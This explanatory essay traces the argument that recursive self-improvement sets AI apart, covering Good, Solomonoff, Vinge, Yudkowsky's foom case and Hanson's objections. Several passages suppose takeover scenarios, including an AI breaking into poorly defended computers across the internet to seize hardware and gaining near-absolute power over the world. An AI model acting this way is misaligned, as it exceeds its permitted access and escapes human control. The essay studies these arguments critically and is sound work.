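# Recursive self-improvement as the feature that sets AI apart from earlier technologies

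## What is recursive self-improvement, and why is it said to set AI apart?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement increases its capacity to make the next one. For example, an AI system might find a better way to train AI systems, and a system trained that way might then find an even better one. The idea goes back to the late 1950s. It matters in debates about whether advanced AI could be catastrophic, mostly because it is the usual answer to one very common objection.

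When steam boilers exploded, early aircraft crashed and power grids failed, engineers studied the failures, governments wrote rules, and each technology became safe enough to live with. Sceptics see no reason why AI should be an exception. Others reply that an AI that is good enough at AI research could work on AI, whereas boilers could not design boilers. The better the AI became, the faster it might change, leaving people less and less time to study each version before the next one arrived.

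The AI theorist Ray Solomonoff gave an early form of this reply in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He wrote that new technologies had usually come in slowly, which gave people time to adjust the technology and the culture to each other. But a scientific community enlarged by artificial researchers might make as much progress in one year as scientists had made in the previous hundred, which included relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission, lasers and computers. Solomonoff was also less impressed than the sceptic by how people had handled earlier technologies. They had had decades to decide what to do with nuclear energy, and he thought they had spent enormous sums on it for relatively little of value.

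### Good's argument

The standard form of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The machine itself is presumably about the best that people could design, so it should be able to design a better one, unless it is already at the limit of what is possible. Its successor would be an even better designer and could repeat the process.

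Good left that repetition implicit. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explicitly describes a chain in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is more capable than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

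"Unquestionably" looks too strong. The premises imply a better successor, but not how much better it will be or how long it will take to build. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the chain could continue forever without the total gain reaching twice the first improvement. Good also assumed more than he needed, since a machine that was bad at poetry and diplomacy could still start the chain if it was better than people at designing AI. Solomonoff saw this, and expected people to use their first human-level machines for mathematics and science, especially computer science.

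Good had considered limits a few years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it its own construction, and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than ever before. He recognised that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but bet against it. Perhaps a brain above a certain size would have insoluble problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for instance by getting bigger.

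The 1965 passage ends with a condition that people often leave out when they quote it. The ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge (1993) includes these words in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The explosion does not depend on the machine being docile, but a happy outcome does. Good (1959) had already said in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

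Good still favored building an ultraintelligent machine. His 1965 paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building one early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. In 1962 he had guessed 1978. The dates were wrong, which is a reason to distrust such forecasts, but this has little bearing on whether the mechanism would work once such a machine existed.

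### Solomonoff, Vinge and "seed AI"

Alan Turing predicted before Good that machines would surpass us. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012), lists his 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". That remark does not mention machines improving themselves.

Solomonoff estimated how fast recursive self-improvement could go. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, which he credited to a few thousand creative scientists and engineers. Once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones, the workforce would have doubled and the halving time would drop to two years. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper still. If ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, cost $100 million, and somebody spends $10 million a year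 on them, Solomonoff's equations give an infinitely large research community after about eleven years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail somewhere before that point, and instead estimated growth of at least a hundredfold.

The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice the rate of progress, and that hardware can always be improved further. Solomonoff admitted that, beyond the hardware technologies already in sight, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He also listed a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement as a critical milestone, and reported that the two best-known attempts had fallen short. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had not got their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, though successful in several other areas, had not devised good rules of thumb for itself.

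Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, broadened the argument. He argued that any intelligence greater than human would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence on a still shorter time scale. He compared this to evolution. Natural selection tests a design by whether the animals that have it survive, while people can run the test in their heads, often thousands of times faster, and Vinge expected machines to gain a similar advantage over people. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but passed over its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

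Vinge's version is a little awkward for the claim that AI in particular is special, because he counted computer networks, closer links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the brain as other routes to the same runaway. If he was right, greater-than-human intelligence is what breaks with the past, and AI is one way of getting it. He also described how the runaway might fail to happen. Engineers would prove unable to automate the design work that better hardware needs, and the performance curves would level off.

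Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known advocate of the argument, said in a mailing-list message of November 1999 that he had invented the term "seed AI". He explained it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defines it as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. A seed AI is meant to improve itself from the start, whereas Good's machine could improve machines because it was better than people at everything.

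In Yudkowsky's default scenario, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent in an "ultrarapid takeoff" and gains the potential for nearly absolute physical power over the world. Good had said nothing about the process happening inside one machine while everyone else made no progress. That addition was a large part of what the economist Robin Hanson disputed with Yudkowsky in 2008, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

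### Getting better, getting better at improving, and exploding

A spam filter gets better at its task every time a user marks a message as junk. But the procedure by which it learns stays as its programmers wrote it, so it learns no more efficiently from the thousandth correction than from the first. Much software improves in this way, but this is not recursive self-improvement.

Recursive self-improvement resembles a child learning to read. Reading speeds up the learning of nearly everything else, including better ways to learn. "Recursive" refers to this feedback, in which one gain increases the capacity for further gains.

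Recursive self-improvement becomes an intelligence explosion only if it speeds up and carries AI far beyond human ability. The feedback alone does not guarantee this. Children who learn to read learn faster afterwards, but their abilities don't grow far beyond everyone else's. The entry on recursive self-improvement at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, overlooks this when it says that once an agent can improve its ability to improve, each step will yield exponentially more than the one before. That might happen, but the steps could also shrink if each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

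The same entry argues that human progress has not been recursive at all, since people still have the brains *Homo sapiens* had fifty thousand years ago. That seems too strict, because writing and mathematics plainly made later discoveries easier. But the entry is partly right: human culture has improved nearly everything that goes into a discovery except the brain, while an AI system could in principle work on its own equivalent of the brain too.

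How much an AI must do itself for the process to count as recursive self-improvement is partly a matter of definition. Ord uses the term very inclusively, for both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. His usage includes cases where people still do almost all of the work, and it applies whether the gains explode, only multiply the speed of progress, or fizzle out. Modest examples of this kind already exist. Researchers have used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, to design a faster way of multiplying matrices, and to help write the code of new AI systems. Leading AI companies talk of handing over more and more of the work of building each system's successor. In Ord's sense, then, the claim that recursive self-improvement has begun is much weaker than it sounds, because it leaves open whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

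### Terms for speed, place and limits

Foom, or hard takeoff, means an intelligence explosion that is very fast and happens inside one project. Locality is the degree to which the gains stay in that project rather than spreading through the economy. Locality is high if a company keeps its best AI for its own researchers and nobody can copy the methods, and low if the company sells access and its rivals catch up within months.

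People now mostly use "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI research automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. Generation time is how long it takes to get from one system to its successor. A generation time of six months means two generations a year, however capable the systems are.

More computing power or more efficient algorithms can make a training run more productive. Effective compute multiplies the two together, so ten times the computing power with algorithms three times as efficient counts as a thirtyfold increase. A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Its prospects depend heavily on the returns to research effort, written *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. An *r* of 2 means that efficiency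 doubles twice each time effort doubles, while an *r* of 0.5 means that it takes two doublings of effort to double efficiency once.

A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits progress no matter how much research labour anyone adds. The usual candidate is computing power for experiments. Bottlenecks can also make two measures of speed differ. Uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. The acceleration factor is the current pace of AI progress divided by the pace in a stated earlier period. If researchers write code three times as fast but wait just as long for chips, their uplift on coding is large, but the acceleration factor may hardly change.

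### The distinguishing claim

The distinguishing claim is that recursive self-improvement makes AI different in kind from earlier technologies. It breaks into five steps:

1. AI is a product of intelligence: people make it better by thinking, writing code and running experiments.
2. Sufficiently capable AI can do that design work.
3. Gains in AI therefore raise the capacity for further gains.
4. No earlier technology did this without human minds in the loop.
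5. The record of earlier technologies is therefore a poor guide to AI.

There is little dispute about steps 1 and 2. Vinge mentions philosophical arguments against thinking machines, such as those of Roger Penrose and John Searle, but people who think AI will be manageable rarely rely on them. The main dispute is over steps 3, 4 and 5.

Step 3, that each gain leads to further gains, is easy to grant in a weak form but hard to establish in the form the argument needs. J. S. Hall, writing on self-improving programs, points out that even if people could, given enough time, build an artificial mind equal to their own, and that mind could build another at the same level, it does not follow that either of them could improve itself without limit. Good's machine starts from a stronger position because it is better than its makers, but the same question applies to every later machine in the sequence.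 The rest of the argument requires gains that stay large enough, and come quickly enough, to keep the process going.

Step 4 depends on its last few words. Earlier tools also helped to make better tools, and in 1993 Vinge was already pointing to computer-aided design as a release from low-level drudgery. If the difference is that human minds were always part of those loops, they are still part of the loop that produces AI. The contrast is therefore between what past technologies did and what a future AI might do, and it gets weaker the more of the work people keep for themselves.

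Step 5 could fail even if the other four hold. The sceptic's examples are of people learning by trial and error, and their lessons carry over to AI as long as there is time for the trials. Ord gives the best reason to think there might not be. Larger jumps between one model and the next would deprive society of the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems, and faster AI progress could leave safety research and public deliberation behind. The strength of this reason depends on how fast progress becomes. If the loop made AI progress 50% faster, there would be less time to learn, but most of the old lessons would still apply. Ord also lists ways laws or companies could restrict the loop, including limits on how much capability may rise in a month and enforced pauses at set levels, which a sceptic could fairly call traditional methods.

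## How did Yudkowsky argue that AI would differ from everything before it?

Yudkowsky argued that AI would differ from earlier technologies because it could redesign its own equivalent of the human brain, which human progress has left unchanged. Once an AI could do this, he argued, the history of human technology would be of little use in predicting what came next. Yudkowsky (2006) made the argument briefly in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book on catastrophic risks. He developed it at length in late 2008, in his blog posts from the debate with Hanson.

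### Five levels of optimisation

Yudkowsky saw evolution, thought and engineering as examples of one activity, which he called optimisation. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, one of the 2008 posts, describes it as hitting small targets in a large search space. If you shake the parts of a car together at random, you will almost certainly not get anything you can travel in. Working cars are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, so anything that reliably produces them is a powerful optimiser. Natural selection counts as one too, although it doesn't think.

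For billions of years nothing in the universe searched cumulatively. If one star burned longer than its neighbours, the next star to form was no more likely to do the same. That changed with the first thing that could copy itself, because each successful copy was a starting point for later ones. Natural selection then produced brains, and brains produced science and machines. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky divides the causes behind a piece of work into five levels, though he admits that the boundaries are partly arbitrary. For a bridge they look like this:

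| Level | What it is | In the case of a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Whatever builds the thinker | Natural selection, which produced the engineer's brain |
| Cognitive | The thinker's own algorithms | The engineer's neural circuitry |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out | Science and mathematics |
| Knowledge | Facts and theories | How gravity works |
| Object level | The actual problem | Designing the bridge |

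Yudkowsky thought progress had sped up each time a new kind of optimiser took over. Natural selection improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate over hundreds of millions of years. Human brains then produced knowledge and technology at an exponential rate or a little faster, though the brains themselves hardly changed. He partly withdrew this last claim in a postscript. Growth in goods and resources looked exponential to him, but he was no longer sure that it made sense to say the same of knowledge.

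Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) imagines how strange the change from natural selection to brains would have looked beforehand. Two observers who have never seen an intelligence argue about the first humans. The Believer expects brains to design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic replies that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing so, that hand axes hardly compare with a dividing cell, and that there must be a law of diminishing returns. Even the Believer turns out to be far too cautious, since his boldest guess is that in a billion years brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years.

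When a reader asked how this was more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was one, and said that if it proved anything, the debate would be over. He wanted it to stop people rejecting a forecast just because it sounded absurd. It does that well, because brains did break the trend that evolution had set, which shows that a trend can hold for a very long time and still end. But we can't infer from one or two such breaks in the history of life how likely AI is to cause another.

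### The part that stayed the same

Many readers told Yudkowsky that humanity was already improving itself. He granted in the 2006 chapter that discoveries make further discoveries easier, but he thought the brain that makes them had hardly changed in ten thousand years. The economic historian Gregory Clark had suggested that some populations might have evolved slightly different habits of work and saving within the last thousand years. Yudkowsky thought that, even if this was true, it was only a minor adjustment, nothing like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

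Yudkowsky used two programming tasks to explain what AI would change. Suppose someone asks a sophisticated AI to write a chess program. The AI uses its knowledge and thinking algorithms to produce the program, but is no better at thinking afterwards. Now suppose the task is to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI uses such an algorithm itself, so it can install any improvement it finds and approach the next problem with a better memory. In terms of the five levels, the object level has become the metacognitive level. The AI's work now shapes its own thinking, which programmers had done for the AI and natural selection had done for humans.

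This loop differs from inventing agriculture, but whether it differs enough to matter depends on how much of our success comes from the brain's algorithms and how much from the culture and tools built on top of them. Yudkowsky thought people underrate the algorithms because they can't see them. For example, we recognize what we are looking at without knowing how the visual cortex does it. He suggested comparing humans with chimpanzees to see what happens when the circuitry varies. Human brains are only about three times as large as you would expect for a primate of our size, yet no amount of schooling will turn a chimpanzee into an engineer. He also said that the huge numbers of facts researchers had typed into older AI programs did nothing without good algorithms underneath.

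This is decent evidence that the cognitive level matters a great deal, but much weaker evidence that an AI could keep improving its own. Natural selection took millions of years to make the changes that separate us from chimpanzees, and we can't tell from the comparison how many similar changes remain or how hard they are to find. Yudkowsky was also picturing the seed AI of his earlier writing, which understands its own source code. An AI that didn't understand its own workings would be in much the same position as a person trying to improve their memory by brain surgery.

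### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky did not expect AI to improve smoothly, and he gave several reasons why progress might jump. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) covers the first three.

A *cascade* is a series of different developments, each of which makes the next possible. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debt, and then to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which could support specialists. Yudkowsky suspected that one person who thinks about a subject for a lifetime contributes more to it than a hundred farmers who occasionally wonder about it. He offered a similar story for the evolution of human intelligence, in which modelling other minds led to language and then to politics. He called this a guess, and said that the fossil record makes it hard to tell the order of events.

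In a *cycle*, the same step repeats and its output becomes the input for the next round. Reinvested interest and nuclear chain reactions both work this way.

An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky's example is calculus, which makes much of physics easier. Insights can set off cascades, but they don't quite cycle, because nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful.

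*Recursion*, which he took up the next day, occurs when a thinker works on its own thinking, as with the memory algorithm. He noted that a program can do this without improving much. An optimising compiler, for example, makes other programs run faster, and you can run one on itself. Suppose that this makes it 20% faster, and that it uses the time it saves to look for more speedups. On Yudkowsky's generous assumptions, each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

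History has many examples of cascades, cycles and insights, though their causes are often hard to separate. AI was supposed to add recursion, but the only examples of it available in 2008 were programs that had soon stopped improving, including Lenat's Eurisko. Yudkowsky's explanation was that these programs were far weaker designers than the people who wrote them, so they ran out of improvements after finding the few they could. That is plausible, but it leaves successful recursion without a precedent. He would have agreed, since the lack of a precedent was part of his argument.

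### The Chicago reactor

Yudkowsky's best-known comparison is with the first nuclear reactor. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from splitting atoms "moonshine". At the time, physicists needed weeks to split a handful of nuclei. Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the reactor by stacking layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court under a university sports ground.

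When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another, is above 1, and every chain of fissions eventually dies out if *k* is below 1. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile, and used neutron-absorbing control rods to hold the reaction back.

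On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 finished, the team withdrew the last rod a little at a time. After each step the radiation rose and levelled off where Fermi had predicted. In mid-afternoon he asked the team to withdraw the rod another twelve inches and told them that this time the radiation would keep climbing. With *k* at 1.0006, the neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes until he stopped the reaction twenty-eight minutes later.

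Yudkowsky contrasted this *k* of 1.0006 with one of 0.9994, which is little more than a tenth of a percent lower. At 0.9994, one stray neutron starts a chain that averages about 1,700 neutrons before ending, while at 1.0006 the total has no limit until something else intervenes. He concluded that an AI might similarly make a huge jump in intelligence after passing some threshold. For an AI, *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. People watching an AI just below the threshold would see modest gains that kept running out, and might reasonably but wrongly expect the next version to behave the same way.

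The reactor shows that a small, gradual change in a feedback loop can produce a sudden change in behaviour. It can't show how quickly AI would improve, because speed also depends on how long each round takes. With *k* at 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. The Chicago pile doubled in two minutes because each round took about a tenth of a second. If an AI project had the same *k* but each round took six months, doubling would take nearly six hundred years. A fast takeoff therefore needs a *k* well above 1, very short rounds, or both, and the comparison is no evidence for either. Fermi had also worked out beforehand what the reactor would do, and he stopped the runaway reaction when he chose to.

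Yudkowsky knew the comparison was loose. Every neutron does the same thing as the last, but an AI can't apply the same improvement twice to the same line of code, so it has to find a new one each time. He thought you could still "blur your eyes a bit" and ask what an AI's average *k* was. One commenter objected that Fermi had a precise mechanism whose predictions he could check, whereas Yudkowsky had not yet produced a quantitative model of his. That objection seems right, and it matters more for AI than for uranium, because *k* was nearly constant from one round to the next in the pile, while in AI it might fall as the easy improvements ran out, or rise as the AI became a better researcher. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, repeats the comparison and emphasises that Fermi understood in advance that he was dealing with an exponential process.

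### The growth equations

Yudkowsky put the effect of feedback into equations with the help of a bond. Suppose it pays $10 a year and you spend the money. You will have received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If *y* is the total received, *t* the time and *m* the yearly payment, then

*y* = *m* · *t*

which is a straight line. If you use each payment to buy more bonds, the payments themselves grow, and the equation becomes

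d*y*/d*t* = *m* · *y*

The left side is the speed at which *y* grows, and *m* is now an interest rate, so *y* grows faster as it gets larger. The solution is *y* = e^(*m* · *t*), the exponential curve of compound interest, which doubles at regular intervals.

The general rule replaces *y* = f(*t*), in which progress depends only on elapsed time, with d*y*/d*t* = f(*y*), in which the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. Yudkowsky used equations like these to explain why he didn't expect past trends to continue, since the future would contain a feedback loop that the past did not. He did not believe that solving them would describe a real self-improving AI.

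Hanson and others objected that loops of this kind were everywhere, and that chip designers already used computers to design computers. Yudkowsky replied in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) by distinguishing weak feedback from strong. His example of weak feedback is a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single bond that pays $500 a year, and claims to be benefiting from recursion, though his money still grows in a straight line, only a slightly steeper one. Yudkowsky suggests testing whether a loop is strong by adding something extra to it and seeing whether growth speeds up. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, the time it took for chips to double in power would rise from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen, and that with computers from 2018 it might fall to seventeen. He admitted that he had never worked at Intel, and a commenter insisted that nobody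 could simulate modern chip designs on computers as old as those from 1998.

He then imagined that the engineers themselves were software running on the chips they designed. In the ordinary world, he took computer speed to grow exponentially with time, as e^*t*. Now let *y* be the amount of time the engineers have experienced. They experience time at the speed of their chips, and the chips get faster with every year of experience, so

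d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, with the solution *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

This curve is far steeper than compound interest and reaches infinity at a definite date, *C*. The first doubling of speed takes eighteen months. The second takes eighteen months of the engineers' time but only nine of ours, the third takes four and a half of ours, and all the later ones are finished within three years of the start. Yudkowsky said that physical limits would prevent this and that the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". Solomonoff had found a similar infinity in his own equations and didn't believe it either. The scenario also leaves out the factor Yudkowsky thought most important, an increase in the engineers' intelligence as well as their speed.

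The example illustrates strong feedback, but it assumes that everything chip design needs speeds up together, including the engineers' sensors and robotic hands. Yudkowsky stated this assumption openly and noted that if sensing and handling things were the scarce resource, the equation should track progress in those instead.

### Why fizzle or run away, with little in between?

Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would "either flatline or blow up". He thought it very unlikely to improve at a pace people would find comfortable, because that would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He expected most early systems to flatline. Programmers would have to keep improving an AI until it could make improvements big enough to lead to others, and after that it would improve rapidly on its own.

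Yudkowsky drew his evidence from the two earlier stages of history. Natural selection is a poor designer that tries small changes near its last success, but it did not slow down on the way to human intelligence. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and a human brain does not need a thousand times as many genes as a chimpanzee's. Human brains then stopped changing but still produced faster and faster technological growth. Yudkowsky reasoned that if unchanging designers could do so much, a designer that improved as it worked was unlikely to keep to a human pace.

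This argument has some force, because a person who expects returns to fall sharply has to explain why they didn't fall on the way from apes to humans. But all the evidence comes from the one lineage that led to us, and it stops at the human level, where Yudkowsky's forecast begins. Pressure for bigger brains may also have varied, and Yudkowsky himself mentioned that sexual selection might have increased it over the last few million years. He also acknowledged that returns might diminish for an intelligent designer even though they had not for blind evolution.

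The equations support Yudkowsky less than he suggested. In one case of diminishing returns, progress follows the square root of time, so getting twice as far takes four times as long. His rule turns *y* = √*t* into d*y*/d*t* = √*y*, and the solution is *y* = *t*²/4. Feedback makes the slowing process speed up, as he would expect, but progress doesn't explode, because each doubling takes longer than the last. The same is true for any other power between zero and one, so many cases fall between a flatline and an explosion. Yudkowsky told a commenter that with such returns the version with feedback would be slower than the original, but by his own rule it eventually becomes faster.

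So he needed reasons to think that real AI progress would miss this middle range. One was that there was no particular reason for AI to improve at a human pace. He thought a process that could take anywhere from minutes to millions of years would probably not happen to take a few decades. Another was that an AI might suddenly gain far more computing power. He imagined one running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. If it broke into poorly defended computers across the internet and gained ten thousand times as much hardware, even a clumsy program might work ten times faster, and every later improvement would run on all those machines. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile that was just below the threshold.

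He also expected a jump when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. But he thought there were too many possible jumps and bottlenecks for anyone to calculate a takeoff's course in advance. A reader asked how he could then call the middle range unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that you don't need to know an asteroid's exact path to estimate how small a region of space it must pass through to hit the Earth. This reasoning works for asteroids because astronomers know roughly where else they might go, but the range of likely paths for self-improving AI was itself in dispute.

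### Why one project?

Yudkowsky expected foom to take weeks or hours, after which one AI could quickly produce technology that would take people decades. He expected this to happen within a single project mainly because nobody else could use the improvements. If an AI found a better way to think, a person could not install it, because human brains would not be modifiable until the AI was already superintelligent. The Believer in his dialogue makes a similar point about chimpanzees, who share about 95% of our genes but did not get 95% of the benefits of human culture. Explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than the chimpanzee's help could save.

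He also thought that intelligence is more powerful when it is concentrated in one mind. Four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one human, but they can't do what a human can. Similarly, a thousand scientists who have divided a field's papers among themselves are not equivalent to one who has read them all and can connect them directly. So an AI that acquired more hardware might gain much more than a society does by adding people. This was an argument from analogy, as he more or less acknowledged, because nobody had compared a hundred human minds with one mind built on a brain fifty times the size.

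These arguments give good reasons to think that people would be left behind, but they don't show that other AI systems would be. A rival project could not put a better algorithm into its researchers' heads, but it might well put one into its own AI if it could buy, copy or rediscover the method. Humans and chimpanzees can't exchange brain designs, whereas programmers exchange software all the time. Yudkowsky thought an economy of AIs trading improvements was unlikely, and expected the project with the best insights to pull ahead. Hanson asked why an innovation made by one AI would not soon spread to the others.

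## What did Hanson object, and where did the debate end?

Hanson objected to the idea that growth would be local, with one project leaving all the others behind. He thought this very unlikely because he expected an AI's innovations to spread, as most innovations do. He did not expect AI to be slow or unimportant, and he thought the whole world economy might one day double every month.

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. He and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should already be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson thought they disagreed most about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky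 put it above 10%.

### Growth modes

Hanson, looking at history as an economist, asked how fast the capability of living things and societies had grown, measured by their population and use of resources. He saw periods of steady growth, which he called growth modes, separated by rare jumps to a faster mode. He counted perhaps four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

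Hanson thought the last three jumps had sped up growth by similar amounts. He estimated that another such jump would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. It now doubles about every fifteen years, so growth would be roughly 180 to 780 times as fast. An economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year. Judging by the timing of the earlier jumps, he thought the next one might already be overdue.

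Yudkowsky objected that a single growth forecast could not fit every possible cause. If the next big innovation was a series of drugs that each added five points of IQ, he could believe the economy would double every seven years. If it was a self-improving AI that could build things molecule by molecule, he saw no reason for the doubling time to be a month. Hanson answered that he didn't think the rate would be the same in both cases, and that he was only giving his best estimate without knowing which innovation would come next.

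Three or four jumps is a tiny sample, and Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. But even if he was right, people would have little time to adjust, because the economy would grow as much in a month or less as it now does in fifteen years. In his view, AI would be another jump in a series that already includes farming and industry, rather than something different in kind, and most of the world might take part in it.

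### How far ahead would one project have to get?

In *What Core Argument?* (2008), Hanson tried to estimate how much a single AI would have to improve to take over the world. He reasoned that it would need about ten billion times the capacity of one person, since the world has nearly ten billion people. Because the AI would start far below the capacity of one person, he guessed that it would have to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. To do that in a week, it would have to double its capacity about every three hours.

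Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He expected programmers to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point. The AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and by more afterwards. That makes this progress less absurd, but one project would still have to achieve it alone.

Hanson thought an AI project's lead would depend on the same things as the lead of a company that makes lawnmowers or phones. The best company gets further ahead if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if whoever grabs a resource first can keep it. It stays closer to the rest if companies buy parts from one another, share standards and learn each other's methods. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads. Hanson thought their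 leads were smaller mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several more. The one he cared about most was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more of this advantage than teams of people who build tools.

### Should we trust a theory that nobody has tested?

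Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's method because it relied on ideas that Yudkowsky had worked out himself and few other people had used. *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008) uses the example of a hammer to explain why this matters. We need to know a hammer's length and the weight of its head to work out how hard it hits, but we need to know that it is long and conducts electricity to decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. Each description, or abstraction, leaves out most of the hammer and is useful only for some purposes. Economists had spent decades finding out which abstractions help to explain growth and innovation, and Hanson thought these were the ones to use for AI.

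Hanson thought a new theory should work on familiar cases before anyone applied it to remote ones. For example, if someone proposes a new kind of matter to explain the vast empty regions of distant space, we should ask where we could find or make some nearby.

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's levels of optimisation against the record of past growth. He took them to imply that growth sped up most when a new optimiser appeared, such as natural selection or human culture, and next most when something improved an existing optimiser, as sex, writing and science did. The record didn't seem to fit. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record and thought that perhaps two of them had improved evolution itself, while none had introduced a new optimiser. Farming and industry seemed to have sped up growth about as much as the arrival of humans had. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as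 farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farming. Scientific thinking had also appeared at many times and places without causing an industrial revolution.

Yudkowsky was surprised, because he had not thought of deriving predictions like these. He wanted to explain how fast a process finds improvements, and said population figures and fossils measure this badly. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunted 20% better but needed 10% more energy would replace the old kind, and there would be fewer wolves. He also thought improvements to an optimiser were rare, so ordinary innovations, some of them huge, would account for most of history.

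This reply saves the theory from Hanson's test, but only by making history weaker evidence for it. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that a change in the optimiser would cause a future speedup if such changes had not caused past ones.

Yudkowsky answered that he used the theory only for easy questions. Human engineers, whose neurons all ran at the same speed, produced the past improvement in computer chips. He was confident that progress would speed up if better-designed minds that think a million times as fast took over the work, though he couldn't say by how much. He compared two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. You might have seen it kill other people, or you might know what the poison does where nerves meet muscles. Only the second would help if nobody had drunk hemlock before, and Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI was a case like that.

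Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas they could have tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. So Hanson's rule can fail for the sort of event they were arguing about, although this doesn't make any particular untested theory more likely. Yudkowsky's example of the faster engineers is convincing about speed, but it gives no reason to think only one company would have them.

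### Content or architecture?

Hanson used *content* for the many small parts of a system that people can change separately, and *architecture* for the few features that everything else depends on. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, projects can share what they have, and a project that works alone will probably fall behind even if its design is clever. If a few insights about architecture can make the whole system much better, one project might get far ahead of the others.

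Hanson's main example of a project built on content was Cyc, for which Lenat was having people enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko, his earlier program, that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. He wanted to give Cyc enough knowledge to start reading, asking questions and learning for itself. Hanson found this reasonable. In his own years in AI he had seen endless variations on a few old architectures, and too little content for any of them to work with.

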